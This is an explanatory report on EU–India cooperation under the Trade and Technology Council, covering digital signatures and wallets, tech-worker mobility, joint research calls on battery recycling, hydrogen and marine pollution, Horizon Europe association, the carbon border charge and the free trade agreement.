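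The two sides took a step on this in January 2026, when they signed an administrative arrangement on "advanced electronic signatures and seals" under the TTC, according to The Brussels Times' *EU, India forge tech alliance to cut reliance on dominant suppliers*. (A seal does for an organisation what a signature does for a person.) In EU law, "advanced" is a middle grade of signature. A court cannot reject an advanced signature merely because it is electronic, but only the highest grade, "qualified", automatically counts as equal to a handwritten one. The Pune director might therefore still have to produce evidence that the signature was hers. An advanced signature should be good enough for most commercial contracts, which companies can conclude in almost any form they like. It would be less useful for a document that the law requires someone to sign by hand.

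Six months later the ministers agreed to continue technical work on e-signatures and other digital trust services, so the software side was evidently unfinished. They also agreed to explore linking digital wallets, including a "possible pilot" between the EU Digital Identity Wallet and DigiLocker. With such a link, an Indian engineer applying for a job in Sweden could send her degree certificate from DigiLocker in a form that the employer's system could verify at once. The business forum had asked for a pilot with clear timelines, but the ministers set no date. The forum had also asked for identity systems that could verify companies as well as individuals.

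A wallet transfers much more personal data than a signature, so it raises data protection problems that a signature mostly avoids. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to send personal data abroad freely only if the Commission has found the other country's protection adequate. Otherwise they need safeguards such as contract clauses. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, by contrast, allows transfers unless the government restricts a particular country. It also lets the government exempt its own agencies, which could be a serious obstacle when a government agency runs the wallet. Participants in the forum wanted a clear legal framework for sharing identity data before any wider launch, and simpler compliance for small companies that have to follow both laws. A small pilot could avoid some of these problems by using only documents that volunteers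 choose to send.

The ministers also promised to promote DPI jointly in third countries. They named no country, system or budget, and The Tribune's summary of the July 2026 statement does not mention the plan. India could offer MOSIP, an open-source identity platform developed in Bengaluru that several governments in Africa and Asia already use, and the EU could offer its long experience of making national systems work across borders. But a government buying an identity system would want to know whose privacy rules came with it, and the EU and India would first have to agree on that.

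### Skills and the movement of technology workers

In the New Delhi statement, the ministers also agreed to work on closing the digital skills gap, explore mutual recognition of certifications and promote legal routes for skilled professionals. The EU and India already had a Common Agenda on Migration and Mobility, which covers regular and irregular migration and social security.

Work on mobility has produced more than the semiconductor talent programme. At the January 2026 summit, the two sides signed a memorandum on a comprehensive framework for mobility. India's Ministry of External Affairs reports that Jaishankar and Virkkunen launched a pilot European Legal Gateway Office in India the following month. The Commission had listed this office for IT workers among its announcements at the AI summit. It also serves students and researchers. The office can make the route to Europe easier to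 follow, but EU member states still decide how many foreign workers to admit.

Recognition of qualifications has moved more slowly. At the June forum, speakers were still asking for it, along with joint courses to teach Indian students about the GDPR and the AI Act. They also saw a role for global capability centres, the offices in India where multinationals do much of their own software and engineering work. A European company with such a centre can employ Indian engineers without relocating them.

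That may suit India better in semiconductors, where it needs experienced people for its new factories and has made talent one of the six parts of Semicon 2.0. An exchange programme of the kind promised in 2025 would bring at least some engineers back with European training. Of the two, only the gateway office exists, and it mainly helps engineers leave India.

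## Clean technology, supply chains and trade

The largest sum in the New Delhi statement is about €60 million for joint research on recycling electric-vehicle batteries, tackling marine plastic litter and making hydrogen from waste. This is also the commitment on which the two sides have made the most progress. They had selected four projects by July 2026, and a fifth should start in 2027. The trade commitments are mostly for talks between officials, and the free trade agreement that the EU and India are about to sign was negotiated separately.

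### How a coordinated call works

The EU and India award the research money through coordinated calls, which are competitions for joint projects. The EU funds the European teams, and an Indian ministry sets money aside for the Indian ones. An Indian university that joins an ordinary Horizon Europe project usually has to find its own funding.

The Indian Ministry of Heavy Industries' *Indicative Guidelines for Indian Applicants* sets out the procedure for the battery call. At least three Indian organisations write a single scientific proposal with at least three European ones from different countries. The European coordinator submits it through the EU's portal, and the Indian coordinator emails an identical copy to the Indian government by the same day. Independent reviewers assess the proposals, and a panel of EU and Indian experts then ranks them. Each proposal gets a mark from 0 to 5 for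 excellence, impact and the quality of its plan. To pass, it needs at least 3 on each and at least 10 in total.

The winners receive two grants under two sets of rules. The Indian organisations are "associated partners" in the European project, so they work on it but do not sign the EU grant agreement or receive EU money. Neither side may pass grant money to the other. This keeps each government's accounts simple, but it leaves the project vulnerable to late funding from either side. If the Indian ministry pays late, for example, the European partners cannot use their own grant to cover the gap.

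### Where the €60 million went

The first two calls opened on 16 May 2025, less than three months after the ministers met, with €41 million between them, according to the EEAS's *EU India join hands to find innovative research solutions to Marine Pollution* (2025). The battery call followed a year later, and the EEAS's *EU and India Launch Major €15.2 Million/~₹169 Crore Joint Initiative* (2026) gives its budget. (A crore is ten million.)

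| Call | EU money | Indian money | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine pollution, 2025 | €12 million | ₹90 crore (about €9.3 million) | SEATRACE, HARMONY |
| Waste-to-hydrogen, 2025 | €10 million | ₹90 crore (about €9.3 million) | BHARAT-EU, BioHAVEN |
| Battery recycling, 2026 | €9.4 million | ₹65 crore (about €5.8 million) | One, to start in mid-2027 |

These amounts come to about €56 million. The European Commission had also counted possible research on wastewater treatment towards the €60 million, which may explain the difference, but there is no sign of a wastewater call so far. The rupee has also fallen, and at the exchange rate the EEAS used for the battery call, the three calls together are worth only about €53 million. That should matter little to Indian teams unless they have to import equipment, since they spend most of their money in rupees.

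BHARAT-EU is one of the two hydrogen projects. Politecnico di Milano (2026) coordinates the European side and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras the Indian side. CORDIS lists 22 partners, nine of them Indian. The team wants to make hydrogen from farm and forestry residues and from the organic part of household waste, in several steps:

1. It turns the waste into gas. Heating woody material with little oxygen produces syngas, mostly hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Microbes can digest wetter waste into biogas, mostly methane and carbon dioxide.
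2. Microbes then convert these gases into more methane.
3. An electrically charged gas, or plasma, splits the methane into hydrogen and solid carbon.

The process makes methane, even though syngas already contains hydrogen, presumably because the last step then leaves carbon as a solid. The team hopes to sell this carbon, along with very pure carbon dioxide from the rest of the process. The target is more than 47 kg of hydrogen per tonne of dry biomass. This is fairly ambitious, since dry plant matter contains about 60 kg of hydrogen per tonne, although some of the hydrogen can come from water.

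The project runs from July 2026 to June 2030, according to *BHARAT-EU*, a page from DBFZ, the German biomass research centre that is choosing the raw materials. The partners will build the process at laboratory scale, test it under conditions closer to industry and use computer models to estimate how a full plant would perform, but any commercial plant would come later.

BioHAVEN, coordinated by a team in Västerås, Sweden, has the same aim. According to CORDIS, it combines methane splitting with hydrothermal gasification, which breaks down waste in very hot water under pressure. This process suits wet waste because the waste does not need to be dried first.

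The two marine projects cover more than the "marine plastic litter" named in the New Delhi statement. SEATRACE, coordinated from Madrid, will study mixtures of pollutants in coastal waters and their effects on seafood and health. CORDIS also lists pilot projects in India to reduce plastic at the worst-affected sites. HARMONY, run from Ancona in Italy, will use AI models to predict how such mixtures affect marine life. CORDIS lists eight test sites for it in the EU and India.

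The battery project should be the most tangible of the five, because the winners have to build an industrial pilot line in India. The line must process several battery types at once in the form of "black mass", the powder left after shredding batteries, and recover lithium, nickel, cobalt and other materials. It must also be able to operate commercially for at least two years afterwards. The Ministry of Heavy Industries leaves much of the risk with the Indian companies, which have to provide the land, pay at least 20% of the Indian costs in cash, and reclaim most of the rest after spending it. The Indian government will also co-own any invention its grant funds, and the Indian partners may not transfer the technology to others for three years. These terms may have deterred some good companies. Applications closed on 15 September 2026, and the ministry plans to announce the result in December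 or January.

### Charging standards and a plastics contest

The clean-technology group is also doing cheaper work on electric vehicle charging. If standards differ, a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to design and test a vehicle or charger twice. In New Delhi the ministers agreed to explore harmonising these standards, after a year of contact between their experts. In January 2024 Indian specialists trained at the laboratory of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in Ispra, Italy, where they learned to test whether vehicles and chargers work together and whether their electronics disturb other equipment. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *EV Charging Technology Workshop* describes a follow-up in Pune on 24 and 25 February 2025, just before the ministers met.

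A second workshop took place in Ispra in March 2026. Its subjects included megawatt charging, wireless charging and two-way charging, in which a parked car feeds electricity back into the grid, according to the Indian trade publication Machinist. Four months later the ministers agreed to set up an "Innovation Hub" on charging technology and testing. The EU's press release gives no location, budget or opening date. The hub would save manufacturers the most if laboratories in India and the EU accepted each other's test results, but the ministers have not promised that.

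In 2025 the EU and India promised to explore cooperation on hydrogen safety standards. In July 2026 they planned to exchange expertise before the end of the year on these standards and on "hydrogen valleys", regions that produce, store and use hydrogen locally.

The New Delhi statement also mentions an "Ideathon", a contest for ideas to reduce marine plastic. It grew out of a European Commission (2024) workshop with Indian experts on monitoring litter. The EEAS reported that more than 75 people attended the launch in September 2025, and applications stayed open until 2 October. A contest like this costs little and can introduce startups to researchers, but it cannot replace the two marine projects.

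### India's way into Horizon Europe

The EU and India use coordinated calls to work around India's position outside Horizon Europe, and they may soon need them less. They opened exploratory talks on Indian membership, or "association", on 6 February 2026. At the July TTC meeting, the ministers said they were ready to negotiate formally, and negotiators started two days later. They finished on 6 November, according to The Brussels Times' *India clears path to join EU's €93b Horizon Europe research programme* (2026), ahead of the year-end target. Both sides still have to complete their internal procedures and sign the agreement. The Commission envisages association from January 2027.

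Full association with Horizon Europe would give Indian organisations a very different position from the one they have as "associated partners" in the coordinated calls. India would pay into the programme, and its universities and companies could then win EU grants directly and lead projects. Indian organisations had taken part in only about 81 Horizon Europe projects before the association talks began, according to Indico Global's *EU–India Launch Exploratory Talks on Horizon Europe Association*.

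The Council of the European Union's negotiating mandate, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/… authorising the opening of negotiations for an agreement* (2026), restricts India's association with Horizon Europe to Pillar II, which funds collaborative research on subjects such as health, energy and digital technology. Jacob (2026), in *Ahead of PM Modi's visit, India, EU conclude negotiations on flagship research*, describes Pillar II as the largest part of the programme, but it excludes the EU's well-known grants for individual scientists. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, so India would join for only one year. But the mandate also covers Indian participation in EU programmes more generally, which could make it quicker for India to join the next research programme and may well be the main reason for joining so late.

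### Supply chains and market access

In New Delhi the trade working group received work plans for three kinds of supply chain. On food, the two sides intend to plan for shortages and share research on crops that can cope with a changing climate. On clean energy, they will exchange information about their solar, offshore wind and hydrogen industries, including investment incentives and how they identify weak points in supply chains.

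The plan for medicines is more specific. It includes mapping vulnerabilities and setting up early-warning systems for active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make a drug work. India makes many of the generic medicines that Europeans take but buys a lot of the ingredients from China, so a stoppage at a Chinese plant could disrupt Indian production and cause shortages in Europe. A useful warning system would need current information about stocks and orders, which companies tend not to share, and the ministers did not say how they would get it. In July 2026 they agreed to strengthen work on the same three supply chains, but there is no public sign of a working alert system.

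Work on market access has produced smaller but firmer results. By February 2025 India had approved several EU plant products for sale, and the EU had added a number of Indian fish and shrimp farms to its list of permitted suppliers. Exporters can use these approvals immediately. India also wanted the EU to recognise its organic farming rules as equivalent, and the EU had taken up the request but not settled it. Plant and animal health rules were on the agenda again in July 2026, along with technical regulations affecting industrial goods.

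The ministers also noted that their officials had compared how they screen foreign investments, such as purchases of ports or chip companies, for security risks. Both sides had tightened their rules in the preceding years, India mainly with Chinese investors in mind. They did not agree to share information about particular investors.

The EU and India called for reform of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a working system for settling disputes. This was slightly awkward for India, which in December 2023 had appealed against a ruling the EU had won over Indian tariffs on phones and other electronics. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so the appeal left the ruling unresolved. The EU and India could settle that case between themselves without waiting for WTO reform.

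### The carbon border charge

The hardest trade subject in the New Delhi statement is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). It puts a price on the greenhouse gases emitted in making certain imports, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. When the ministers met, importers only had to report these emissions. The charge applies to goods imported from January 2026, and importers start buying the certificates to cover it in 2027.

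Suppose making a tonne of Indian steel releases 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €80 per tonne. The full charge would be €200 per tonne of steel. At first the importer pays much less, because the EU deducts an amount to match the free emission permits that European steelmakers still receive. Both the permits and the deduction end by 2034.

India objects that the EU's carbon border charge imposes European climate policy on a poorer country that has contributed far less to global warming per person. Under the UN climate agreements, richer countries are supposed to do more, and India sees the charge as a trade barrier that shifts some of the cost onto its exporters. It also complains about the paperwork. A small foundry may never have measured its emissions, and having them verified can cost a lot relative to its sales to Europe.

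The EU argues that its own steelmakers already pay for their emissions, and that if importers did not, production could move abroad with no gain for the climate. The EU also deducts any carbon price the producer has paid at home, so India, which has been setting up a carbon market, could keep the revenue by charging for carbon itself. This is a good response to the charge of protectionism but a weaker one to the complaint about fairness, because India would still have to raise its carbon price to European levels to avoid paying anything.

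The TTC could not resolve this, because only a change in EU law can alter the charge. In the text the EEAS published, the ministers acknowledged the difficulties, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, and agreed to "continue addressing them". The EU later exempted importers who bring in less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year. That helps an Indian foundry if its European customers are small, but not if it supplies a large carmaker. The EU's press release on the July 2026 meeting does not mention the charge. India got slightly more from the free trade negotiations, where the EU committed to giving India any flexibility on CBAM that it grants to another country.

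### The free trade agreement

Only the free trade agreement can bind the EU and India to cut tariffs. The TTC's ministers described their work as complementing the negotiations for that agreement, and there is little evidence that it sped them up much. The results of one are easily credited to the other because both involve some of the same people, including Piyush Goyal and Maroš Šefčovič.

The European Commission put trade in goods between the EU and India at €124 billion in 2023 and trade in services at €60 billion, a third of it digital. Negotiators concluded the free trade talks in January 2026, less than a month after the leaders' end-2025 deadline, and lawyers finished checking the text in August, according to Business Standard's *PM Modi to visit Brussels in Dec to attend FTA signing* (2026).

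The two sides now plan to sign their free trade agreement in Brussels on 16 December 2026. Jean-Eric Paquet, the EU's ambassador to India, confirmed the date on 27 November (*India-EU FTA 'ready' for Dec 16 signing during PM Modi's Brussels visit*, Times of Oman, 2026). Tariffs will not fall that day, because the European Parliament must still consent and India must complete its own approval. In July, Šefčovič said the EU was working "flat out" to ratify the agreement by 2027 (*The EU is working "flat out" to ratify a free trade agreement*, Science|Business).

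The trade agreement could take over some of the TTC's trade work once it is in force. EU trade agreements normally set up committees on plant and animal health and on technical rules, subjects the TTC's third working group has been handling. An Indian shrimp exporter with a complaint could then cite a legal text and would have little reason to raise the complaint at the TTC.
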